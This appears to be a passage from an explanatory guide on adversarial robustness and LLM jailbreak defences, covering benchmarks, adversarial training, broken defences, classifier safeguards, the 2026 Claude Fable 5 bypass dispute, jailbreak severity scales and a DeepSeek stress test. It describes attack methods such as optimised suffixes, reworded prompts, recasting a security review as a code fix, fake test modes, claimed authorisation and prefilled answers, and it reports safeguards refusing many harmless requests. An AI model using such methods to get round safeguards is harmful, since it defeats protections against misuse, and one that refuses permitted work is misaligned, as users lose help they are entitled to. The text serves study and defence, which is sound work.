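Success rates usually don't measure whether the model's answers are correct. HarmBench deliberately counts an attack as successful even if the model tries the harmful task and fails. A StrongREJECT judge rates how convincing an answer is, and a confident wrong answer may well be convincing. Timm and colleagues required answers detailed enough for an expert to check, but did not have experts check them.

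One alternative is to compare the answer with one from a model without safeguards. For *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), researchers gave attackers eight harmful questions and counted an answer as a success only if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's answer. This can matter because jailbreaks sometimes make answers worse, although *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that the loss is smaller in more capable Claude models.

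Even a correct answer may add little to what a search engine offers. Souly and colleagues chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, partly so that publishing the models' answers would do no harm. A high score on their benchmark therefore shows that a model's refusals failed, but not that an attacker gained anything new.

Mazeika and colleagues ran a small test of this. One of them took 20 random requests from each of three collections and spent ten minutes searching for answers on Google. The search turned up answers to 50% of the requests from AdvBench and 55% of those from MaliciousInstruct, another older collection. It turned up none for the HarmBench requests that came with their own background material, such as one for an email to mislead a particular voter about election fraud. The models they tested complied with this kind of request considerably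 more often than with HarmBench's other text requests.

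## Which defences have been tried, and what happened to them?

The defence that has held up best for image classifiers is to attack them during training. The developer computes adversarial examples while the network is still learning and trains it to label them correctly. This is adversarial training, which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014. Mądry and colleagues later wrote it as a single objective:

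minimise over θ the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over δ in *S* of J(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

As before, θ stands for the network's parameters and J for the loss. *S* is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, such as all those that change no pixel by more than ε. In the bracketed part, the attacker looks for the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most. The developer chooses parameters that keep even that loss low. In practice, the developer runs projected gradient descent on each batch of training images, then adjusts the parameters using the altered images.

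If the worst loss were small for every image, no permitted perturbation could fool the network. But projected gradient descent only estimates the worst loss, so training with it doesn't prove that a network is safe.

It also costs ordinary accuracy, and the earlier example with two features shows why. The class averages differ by 4 in feature A and by only 0.4 in the less noisy feature B. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.2 can move an average example halfway to the other class in B, but only a twentieth of the way in A. The best classifier under this attack ignores B completely:

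| Linear classifier | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uses both features | 92% | 74% |
| Ignores feature B | 84% | 82% |

Feature B is real evidence, and a classifier that gives it up makes more ordinary mistakes.

Real networks show the same trade-off. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench, a leaderboard for robust image classifiers, with ordinary classifiers. On CIFAR-10, where the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255, the best robust model labels 75.28% of images correctly under a standard set of four attacks. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% in 2017. On unaltered images, the best robust model scores 93.6% and the best ordinary classifier scores 99.5%. On ImageNet, with half the permitted change, the 30 robust models average 46.7% under attack and 73.1% on unaltered images, compared with 91% on unaltered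 images for the best ordinary classifier.

Some of the gap exists because the record-holding ordinary networks have better designs. When Bunzel compared CIFAR-10 models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, the average loss of accuracy was 7.6 percentage points instead of 12.

### Certified robustness

A network that survives every known attack may still fail against a better one. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) described a way to rule out such failures for small perturbations. The method takes any classifier, runs it on many copies of a picture with random noise added to each, and returns the most common label.

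Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ in every pixel value, and f gives the most common label with probability *p*₁ and the runner-up with probability *p*₂. Then no perturbation with an L2 size below *R* can change the answer:

*R* = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and σ is 0.5, *R* is 0.64.

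The guarantee works because the noise is much larger than the perturbation. A small change to the picture shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap and f must give similar answers on both. In the worst case, f has a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of the attack, and *R* is how far the attacker would have to push the cloud before another label became as common as the top one. The proof assumes nothing about f, so it applies to networks of any size.

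On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer for 49% of images against any perturbation within a radius of 0.5, using a classifier that was right 67% of the time without an attack. At a radius of 3, the guarantee covered 12% of images, and accuracy without an attack was 44%. These radii are small. A perturbation of size 0.5, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour photograph, changes each value by a third of a brightness step, while RobustBench's ImageNet test lets the attacker change each value by up to four steps.

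The method is also slow because the classifier has to label many noisy copies of each picture. The probabilities are estimated from those copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, which the user can set.

### Defences that broke

Most other image defences failed once somebody designed an attack against them. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026).

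*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had just accepted. All were supposed to resist white-box attacks, but none came with a proof. Seven worked by spoiling the gradient, which made adversarial examples harder to find but didn't remove them. Some used operations that have no useful gradient, some added randomness, and some ran such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew enormous. The researchers found ways to recover a usable gradient, and broke six of these defences completely and the seventh partly. The network from Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy under attack.

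Athalye and colleagues tested nearly all the relevant papers from one conference instead of choosing easy targets, so seven out of nine is a fair measure of how often such defences failed at the time. They also listed signs that a defence has merely spoiled the gradient. For example, a one-step attack may do better than one with many steps, or random guessing may find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.

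*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen more published defences, even though their designers had already tried adaptive attacks on them. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, so the team had to fit each attack to its defence.

In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini describes a later example, a defence that had appeared at a top security conference. When Carlini ran its creators' own attack, the classifier's accuracy went up instead of down. Carlini then changed one character in the code to reverse the direction of the attack, and accuracy fell to 5%, compared with 92% on ordinary images.

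### Why the image recipe does not fit prompts

Carlini used his talk to warn people working on language models. Researchers had written more than 9,000 papers on adversarial examples in ten years, but the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 had levelled off after 2020, even though image defences are relatively easy to test. Carlini could tell within two days whether an image defence worked, and he thought nobody knew how to do that for a language model.

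Carlini thought language models might be easier to defend than image models, because there are far fewer possible prompts than possible images. But it would be hard to know whether a defence had succeeded.

Adversarial training also depends on the set *S*. For images, a limit on how much each pixel can change defines the range that training must cover, but prompts have no agreed limit. If *S* includes only small edits, attackers can use prompts outside it, and if it includes every text with the same purpose, developers have no practical way to search it.

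Even image classifiers trained on adversarial examples are robust only to perturbations within the size limit used in training. Athalye and colleagues note that training against perturbations limited by one measure of size gives limited protection against those limited by other measures.

Searching for the worst case is also much slower for text. Mądry and colleagues tested an image network with 20 gradient steps per picture, while GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find one 20-token suffix. Adversarial training would have to repeat a search like this for every example as the model changed.

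Developers have therefore often trained language models on known attacks. Nasr and colleagues compare this with early work on images, where training on a fixed set of perturbations gave little protection against new ones. They tested 12 defences for language models. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The researchers allowed themselves plenty of computing power and, in some tests, extra information about the defence, so their results show that it is possible to break these defences, but not that it is easy or takes little computing power.

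### Seven safeguards on the same requests

It is hard to compare defences when each has its own test. In August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tried seven safeguards on the same 100 harmful requests, using Vicuna-7B as the main target. One attack added a fixed computed suffix. Another searched for combinations of fluent sentences that would work, and a third used a language model to rewrite its own prompts. The second and third were adaptive. The last column gives the share of 100 harmless requests on similar topics that didn't get an answer:

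| Safeguard | Fixed suffix | Fluent sentences | Attacker model | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Reminder to refuse, in the system prompt | 13% | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Filter for unnatural text | 0% | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Check for odd tokens | 32% | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Probe of an early layer | 32% | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Probe of a middle layer | 29% | 73% | 21% | 26% |
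| Randomised copies of the prompt | 5% | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 0% | 3% | 19% | 26% |

With no safeguard, the success rate of attacks written as fluent sentences had a 95% confidence interval of 69% to 79%. Five of the seven safeguards tested left the rate within that range. The guard model, a separate network that classifies prompts and answers, cut it to 3%.

A language model judged whether the answers were harmful. One of the researchers read 618 of them, many chosen because they were hard to judge, and rated more of them harmful than the model had. That could matter for small differences in the table, but not for the gap between 74% and 3%. The larger limitation is that Vicuna is old, small and weakly trained to refuse.

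### Safety training and reminders

Safety training makes attacks less likely to succeed, but it can also make a model refuse far too many harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated their tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has stronger safety training than Vicuna. With no added safeguard, the fluent attack succeeded 15% of the time on Llama 2, compared with 74% on Vicuna. However, Llama 2 refused 50% of the harmless requests, compared with 8% for Vicuna. On OR-Bench, a separate benchmark for unnecessary refusals, Llama 2 refused 88% and Vicuna 16%.

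Even the 15% was an underestimate. The same search, run against Llama 2 with another safeguard in place, found prompts that the original search had missed and that worked 42% of the time on the unprotected model.

Extra training against known attacks did badly in tests by Nasr and colleagues. A fixed set of attacks reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, one such defence against prompt injection. An adaptive attack raised that rate to 96%.

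A simpler approach is to add instructions to the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted part of the text and tells the model to focus on it, while prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. In the table above, the reminder to refuse helped against the attacker model but not against fluent sentences. It also made Vicuna refuse 39% of harmless requests.

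### Filters for unnatural text

Perplexity filters block very improbable text, so they are well suited to stopping suffixes computed by an optimiser. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), they caught every prompt the optimiser produced, but also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts.

Attackers could then change their objective to favour text that looked more normal. The resulting prompts almost always got past a filter that scored the whole text at once, but only 20% passed a version that scored short stretches separately. Making the text look even more normal stopped the attack from working, so the second filter did limit computed suffixes.

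Attackers who write ordinary sentences don't face that limit. The filter that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested blocked every prompt with the computed suffix but none of the 100 fluent prompts. In their test, Vicuna refused the same 8% of harmless requests with or without the filter. They had set it to block only 1% of a separate collection of ordinary instructions, which may explain why it interfered so much less with harmless requests than the 2023 filters did.

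### Randomised copies of the prompt

*SmoothLLM* (2023) applies the idea behind randomised smoothing to text. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and gives them all to the model. The user gets a refusal if most of the answers are refusals, and otherwise gets one of the answers that is not a refusal.

Changing some of a prompt's characters works well against computed suffixes because they are fragile. Inserting random characters equal to 10% of a GCG suffix's length, or replacing a block of that size, cut the attack's success rate to below 1%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports success rates near zero for two other suffix attacks.

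The vote helps only if changing the characters usually stops the attack. Suppose each of five copies independently has a 20% chance of producing a harmful answer. The chance that at least three do so is about 6%. But a good language model, like a person, can read a paragraph with some wrong letters in it, so a well-written prompt may still work on most of the altered copies. If it works on 80% of them, the vote raises its success rate to 94%.

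In tests by Alotaibi and Ahmed, this defence reduced the success rate of fluent attacks on Vicuna from 74% to 65%. The improvement was statistically significant, but the share of harmless requests that Vicuna failed to answer rose from 8% to 20%. The defence also has to run the model several times for every prompt.

The defence may even have made Llama 2 more vulnerable. On the same 100 prompts, attacks succeeded 53% of the time with the defence and 42% without it. With so few prompts, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). If the increase is real, the altered characters may have disrupted Llama 2's refusals more than they disrupted the attack.

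### Training on internal representations

Some defences use the model's internal state, which disguising a prompt might not change. The best-known is circuit breakers, training meant to interrupt the internal states behind harmful answers. Nasr and colleagues broke it on 100% of the HarmBench requests they tried. They say it failed for the same reason as other training defences, because the developers had trained against attacks they already had.

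A probe is a small classifier that computes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers and flags the prompt if the total is too high. It leaves the model unchanged. The middle-layer probe in the table blocked 89% of plain harmful requests but none of the fluent attacks, which had moved its score well into the harmless range. The probe also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 8% to 26%.

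The early-layer probe was better at telling two harmless collections of text apart than at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so it had probably learned to recognise topics or styles rather than harm.

Block rates can make a probe look more useful than it is. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 48 of 100 attacked requests, but the attack had succeeded on only one of those 48 without any safeguard.

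### Safety classifiers

The guard model in the table is a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters. Fluent sentences from the sentence search got past it 3% of the time, the lowest rate in that column, but the attacker model got past it 19% of the time, close to the 22% it achieved with no safeguard. More attempts can't explain the attacker model's higher rate, since it tried about 24 prompts per request and the sentence search tried about 720. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, the sentence search produced text that the guard flagged as a jailbreak, while the attacker model reworded the request until the guard classified it as harmless.

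Smaller classifiers for prompt injection did worse. Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against a fourth, PIGuard. They could see each classifier's confidence score, which an outside attacker normally couldn't. They still recommend including classifiers, which are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks, as one part of a defence.

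Developers often combine safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this by attacking all seven at once. Fluent attacks succeeded 2% of the time, which was not measurably lower than the rate against the guard model alone. Without the guard model, 57% succeeded against the other six together, compared with 65% against the best of them alone. When the researchers tested the six separately, only 47% of attempts got past every one, so combining the separate results made the six together look safer than they were.

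The seven safeguards together were also nearly unusable. They refused 83% of the harmless requests, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. They also refused 398 of the 400 harmless requests from OR-Bench.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic put much more effort into a narrower problem with its Constitutional Classifiers, which cover requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is allowed, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what is not, such as helping someone obtain restricted chemicals. A language model that was never trained to refuse writes requests and answers for each rule. The researchers then have these translated, reworded and disguised with known jailbreaks, and train two classifiers on the results.

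The input classifier reads the prompt, and the output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. After every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate gets too high, the answer stops there.

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it, with rewards of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants had to get answers to ten harmful questions, and the researchers estimate that they spent more than 3,000 hours in total trying. Nobody got all ten answers with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One person seemed to, but only because a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

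That prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use, so the researchers trained a new version aimed at chemical weapons. With it, the model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts that were not in the training data, compared with 14% without classifiers. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and used 23.7% more computing. The two experiments support different conclusions because people attacked the prototype for thousands of hours, while the evidence for the new version came from automated tests.

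Later attacks exposed weaknesses in the design. The output classifier could not see the prompt, so it sometimes missed an answer whose meaning depended on the prompt. Other attacks split the request into harmless-looking pieces and had the model disguise its answer. These attacks could make the model's answers much worse. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and 49% under another.

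*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes three successive changes. An "exchange classifier" evaluates the answer together with the prompt. A two-stage system checks every exchange with a small classifier and sends only suspicious ones to a better classifier. In the production system, the first check is a probe of Claude's internal state, which adds almost no computation because it uses values the model has already computed. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the final decision combines both scores.

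People tried to break each version using eight harmful questions. A high-risk flaw is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them:

| Version | Computing cost, relative to the old system | High-risk flaws found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
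| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is clearly large, but the improvement in security is less certain because testers found so few flaws. If the production system were no more secure than the two-stage one, and attempts were independent, testers would still find at most one flaw in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time. Even if it were no more secure than the old system, that would happen about 12% of the time. The tests also used different Claude models, questions and rewards.

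No participant found a universal jailbreak for the production system in about 1,736 hours of attempts. Participants in the two-stage system's reward programme didn't find one either, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that system with substantial effort and automated tools.

Used alone, Anthropic's probe let through about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes stopped none of the fluent attacks. Anthropic's probe uses every layer, monitors the answer as well as the prompt, and was trained on a much more varied set of attacks. But nobody had designed the recorded attacks to fool it, and the earlier probes also looked good until someone designed attacks to fool them.

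The drop in refusals was also smaller than in Anthropic's headline comparison, which sets the production system's 0.05% against the 0.38% reported in 2025. The old system in the table, set up for the new tests, refused only 0.073% of requests. The 0.05% is an average over all requests to Claude, and the rate is probably higher for people with scientific questions, since the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A developer can also choose to block more, as Anthropic did when it gave Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers a wider safety margin than those of earlier models.

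## When does an ordinary request count as a jailbreak?

On June 12, 2026, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 because Amazon researchers had reported a way around its safeguards. Anthropic had released the model three days earlier with unusually cautious classifiers. The researchers' method was largely to ask the model to fix some code. Programmers make that request every day, so people disagreed about whether it was a jailbreak and, if so, how much it mattered.

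### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 together with Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defensive security work. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Amazon called administration officials on the night of June 11, and at least five other companies called that night or the next morning.

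The June 12 order was an export control that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), says the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1.

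The most detailed public account of the Amazon report comes from Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read it because Anthropic asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they then asked it to "fix this code". They turned the output into scripts for testing the repairs, which took several manual steps.

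Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the result differently. It says the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them.

Both descriptions can be true. Suppose a program should let people open only their own files but fails to check who is asking. The repair adds that check, and a good test requests someone else's file and confirms that the program refuses. The same test retrieves the file when run on an unrepaired copy.

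### What each side argued

*US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) summarises a post on X in which David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, made the government's case. Sacks said a trusted partner had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable from the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. Officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is clearly serious, and said Anthropic itself had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

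This argument doesn't depend on the reported flaws being important. Only safeguards keep Fable's users from Mythos's abilities, and officials couldn't tell from one hole how many others there were. An official told Axios that other models fell short of Mythos, so the administration didn't regard them as national security threats. On that view, a hole in a weaker model's safeguards matters less because the model can do less harm.

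Amazon has said little publicly. Its spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask large cloud providers for advice on security risks, and that Amazon keeps those discussions private. In Amazon's favour, it had invested billions in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason not to cause trouble for Anthropic.

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that a general rule of withdrawing a model over one narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases by every leading developer. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

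Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of an exploit. These results are Anthropic's best evidence, but the company ran the tests itself while its most capable models were off the market. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that it was also preparing to sell shares to the public.

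The two sides also disagreed about what happened before the order. An Anthropic source told Axios that officials gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down without providing details of the threat. An administration official said that officials had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable. So Anthropic seems to have refused to withdraw the model, but it is less clear that it refused to fix a flaw it understood.

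Moussouris agreed with Anthropic that the order was a mistake. She argued that finding a flaw, repairing it and testing the repair is the most valuable thing AI can do for defenders, and that no developer could remove this ability without making the model less useful to them. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, had created a similar problem in 2013 when it added rules on "intrusion software" broad enough to cover ordinary defensive work. Moussouris served on the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions.

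Anthropic chose Moussouris to read the report, though she told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Willison called the ban absurd because coding models are supposed to fix bugs, and security holes are the most important ones.

Other outsiders found weaknesses in Fable's safeguards without treating them as a reason for a ban. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that when the bug-bounty firm 0DIN tested Fable 5 on its first day, 11 previously known jailbreaks worked. The firm counted 91 that worked on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. If any working jailbreak were grounds for withdrawal, the older models should have been withdrawn first. The administration could reply that the older models were less dangerous, but that argument depends on what a jailbreak unlocks rather than whether one exists.

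### The same sentence from a defender and an attacker

A program's maintainer and an attacker can both paste its code into a model and ask for a fix. The maintainer installs the repair, while the attacker compares the old code with the new to find the flaw, then looks for computers still running the old version. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls such uses of language models "inherently dual use" in its 2026 report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*.

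In the jailbreaks discussed earlier, such as role-play and Base64, the attacker hides or excuses a request that the developer clearly wants the model to refuse. Here there may be nothing to hide. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power supply | Block |
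| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can | Allow many, but block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing simple or already identified flaws | Allow |

"Fix this code" could belong in any of the last three categories. If the flaw is already known, the request is benign. If the model has to find the flaw first, the category depends on whether other models could have found it too. The user may not know whether they could, and the request alone doesn't show it. A classifier that reads the model's reply has more information, but it would still have to judge what other models can do.

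Anthropic says that whether high-risk work is legitimate depends on who is doing it and what authorisation they have. An employee testing a bank's defences and a thief attacking the bank may want the same help. Anyone can claim to be the employee, so a developer would have to check identities or permissions outside the conversation. Anthropic plans to keep blocking high-risk work on Fable until it has better ways to restrict access to users it knows are legitimate.

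Even so, Fable refused to review the code for flaws but supplied the same information as a repair. If finding those flaws was harmless, the refusal was the mistake; otherwise, the repair was. Moussouris and the administration disagreed about which.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic says the inconsistency arose because it deliberately set the classifiers to block requests that were probably safe but had a small chance of being harmful. It called these requests the "safety margin".

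An invented example shows what a wide margin like Fable's costs. Suppose that 100,000 people ask for help with code and 100 of them intend harm:

| Setting | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow margin | 90 of 100 | 999 of 99,900 (1%) |
| Wide margin | 99 of 100 | 4,995 of 99,900 (5%) |

The wider margin blocks nine more harmful requests and 3,996 more harmless ones, or 444 harmless requests for each extra harmful one. That may be worthwhile if a single successful attack could shut down a hospital, but not if the attacker could get the same help from another model.

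The margin also means that someone who gets slightly past the classifier may only reach material that Anthropic considered harmless anyway. Anthropic counts the Amazon technique among these minor jailbreaks. It distinguishes them from narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones. On June 30 it said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, although claims of universal jailbreaks came later.

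The distinction is sensible, but it makes raw counts of jailbreaks hard to interpret. Blocking a wider range of harmless requests creates more possible jailbreaks that do no damage. The developer can also easily answer any embarrassing report by saying the request fell within the margin, because outsiders can't see exactly where the margin ends and the harmful requests begin.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure does not cover other ways of asking for the same help. The company admitted that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. This partly supports Moussouris's earlier warning that any attempt at a fix would weaken the model for defence.

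When the classifier blocks a request, Fable passes it to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same exploit demonstration. If it answers, both the user and an attacker may lose little. The arrangement makes sense if the aim is to withhold what only Fable can do, but by that measure blocking this technique achieved very little.

### A scale for severity

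After restoring access, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks in cybersecurity, which it was developing with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other partners. It runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. (CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity.) Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four scores add up to give the level:

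- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. A score of 4 means that it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. If the score is 0, grading stops at CJS-0.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
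- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. A technique that works on the first or second try scores high, and one that takes skilled prompting and many retries scores low.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public one gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping secret, scores 0.

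The last two criteria measure how much skill at jailbreaking an attacker needs, with higher scores for less skill. Anthropic separates them because finding a technique and using it can take very different amounts of skill. Skill at hacking is counted under capability gain instead. If a jailbroken model produces many wrong answers and only an expert can pick out the right ones, the capability gain is smaller.

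Suppose a tester spends three months developing a 40-message conversation that gets a model to find many kinds of flaw that no other tool can. The conversation needs careful steering and often fails, and the tester keeps it secret. Later, somebody reduces it to one reliable prompt and posts it online. A year after that, free tools can find the same flaws.

| Criterion | Secret conversation | Public prompt | After other tools catch up |
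|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Breadth | High | High | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | Low | High | Not scored |
| Discoverability | 0 | Full marks | Not scored |

Between the first two columns, the total rises only because the attack takes less skill. In the last column, the jailbreak falls to CJS-0 even though the prompt still works. Anthropic makes the same point with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had found the flaw before any other tool could, but one that finds it today adds nothing.

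Graders may raise the final level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique uncovers a critical new flaw in widely used software, or if the developer has no quick way to block the technique.

The scale would not have settled the June dispute by itself, because the result depends mainly on a comparison with other models, and Anthropic made that comparison itself. If Anthropic's tests were right, the capability gain was zero and grading would stop at CJS-0. If officials were right that the technique gave access to some of Mythos's special abilities, the gain was above zero and the other scores would count. Discoverability would then get the maximum score, at least once Moussouris had published the wording.

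### Who decides the score?

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Gleave complains that developers listen to outside researchers but dispute how severe their findings are, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee any action. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies, so the criticism is informed, but Gleave also has an interest in how developers treat testers.

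In June, before Anthropic published its draft, CNAS had proposed that government bodies reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on models from different companies. That would have provided an independent check of Anthropic's main claim. CNAS also proposed four criteria. Three overlap with Anthropic's, but the fourth, "depth", has no direct equivalent. It measures whether a jailbreak works for one reply, a whole conversation or a long task carried out by an AI agent. Depth could matter a great deal in hacking, where an attack may take many steps.

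Another problem is that adding the scores together lets high scores on the last two criteria offset low scores on the first two. A weak jailbreak that is easy and public could therefore get the same total as a powerful one that few people could find or use. Graders can only raise a level, which helps with underrated jailbreaks but not overrated ones.

Severity scales for jailbreaks are modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaks will never be fully solved, so organisations need a standard measure of severity to set priorities. 0DIN already had a different score, from 0 to 10. Its *JEF Framework Expansion Giving Back to the AI Safety Community* explains that the score combines how much prohibited content the model produces, the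 technique's "blast radius", and how easily an attacker can adapt the technique to other subjects.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style system for the industry. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria closely resemble the first three in Anthropic's draft. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, so an agreement among its members on a scale would not by itself give outsiders a say in the scores.

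## Have better defences made attacks hard again?

Better defences have made attacks hard again on a few commercial models, mainly on the subjects their developers guard most closely. Other capable models are still easy to jailbreak, including one that refused every harmful request when testers asked directly.

### A copied prompt that still worked

That model was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, describe how they tested it for FAR.AI in May 2026. It blocked all their direct requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. Then they tried three attacks, which together succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area:

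| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time | What the attacker has to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak that pretends the model is in a test mode | 100% | 15 minutes | The user's message |
| Claim that the user has special authorisation | 99.6% | 45 minutes | The message and the system prompt |
| Writing the start of the model's answer for it | 99.6% | 150 minutes | Both of these and the start of the answer |

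The public jailbreak took the least skill. Somebody had written it for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared it on social media. It worked unchanged on the new model for request after request, so a person who found it needed only an account with DeepSeek's online service.

Struppek and colleagues describe all three as low-skill attacks because none requires complex programming or advanced knowledge of machine learning. But professionals developed the other two, and a beginner might have needed much longer than 45 or 150 minutes. The write-up also doesn't give the number of requests or describe the judge, and a lenient judge could have raised the rates. However, Struppek and colleagues report that the answers were highly detailed and that the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

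DeepSeek can block the prompt on its own service, but it can't change copies that people have already downloaded. Anyone with a copy can also remove the model's refusals, so they don't need a jailbreak, though running such a large model takes expensive hardware. Many more people can use a prompt that works through a cheap online service.

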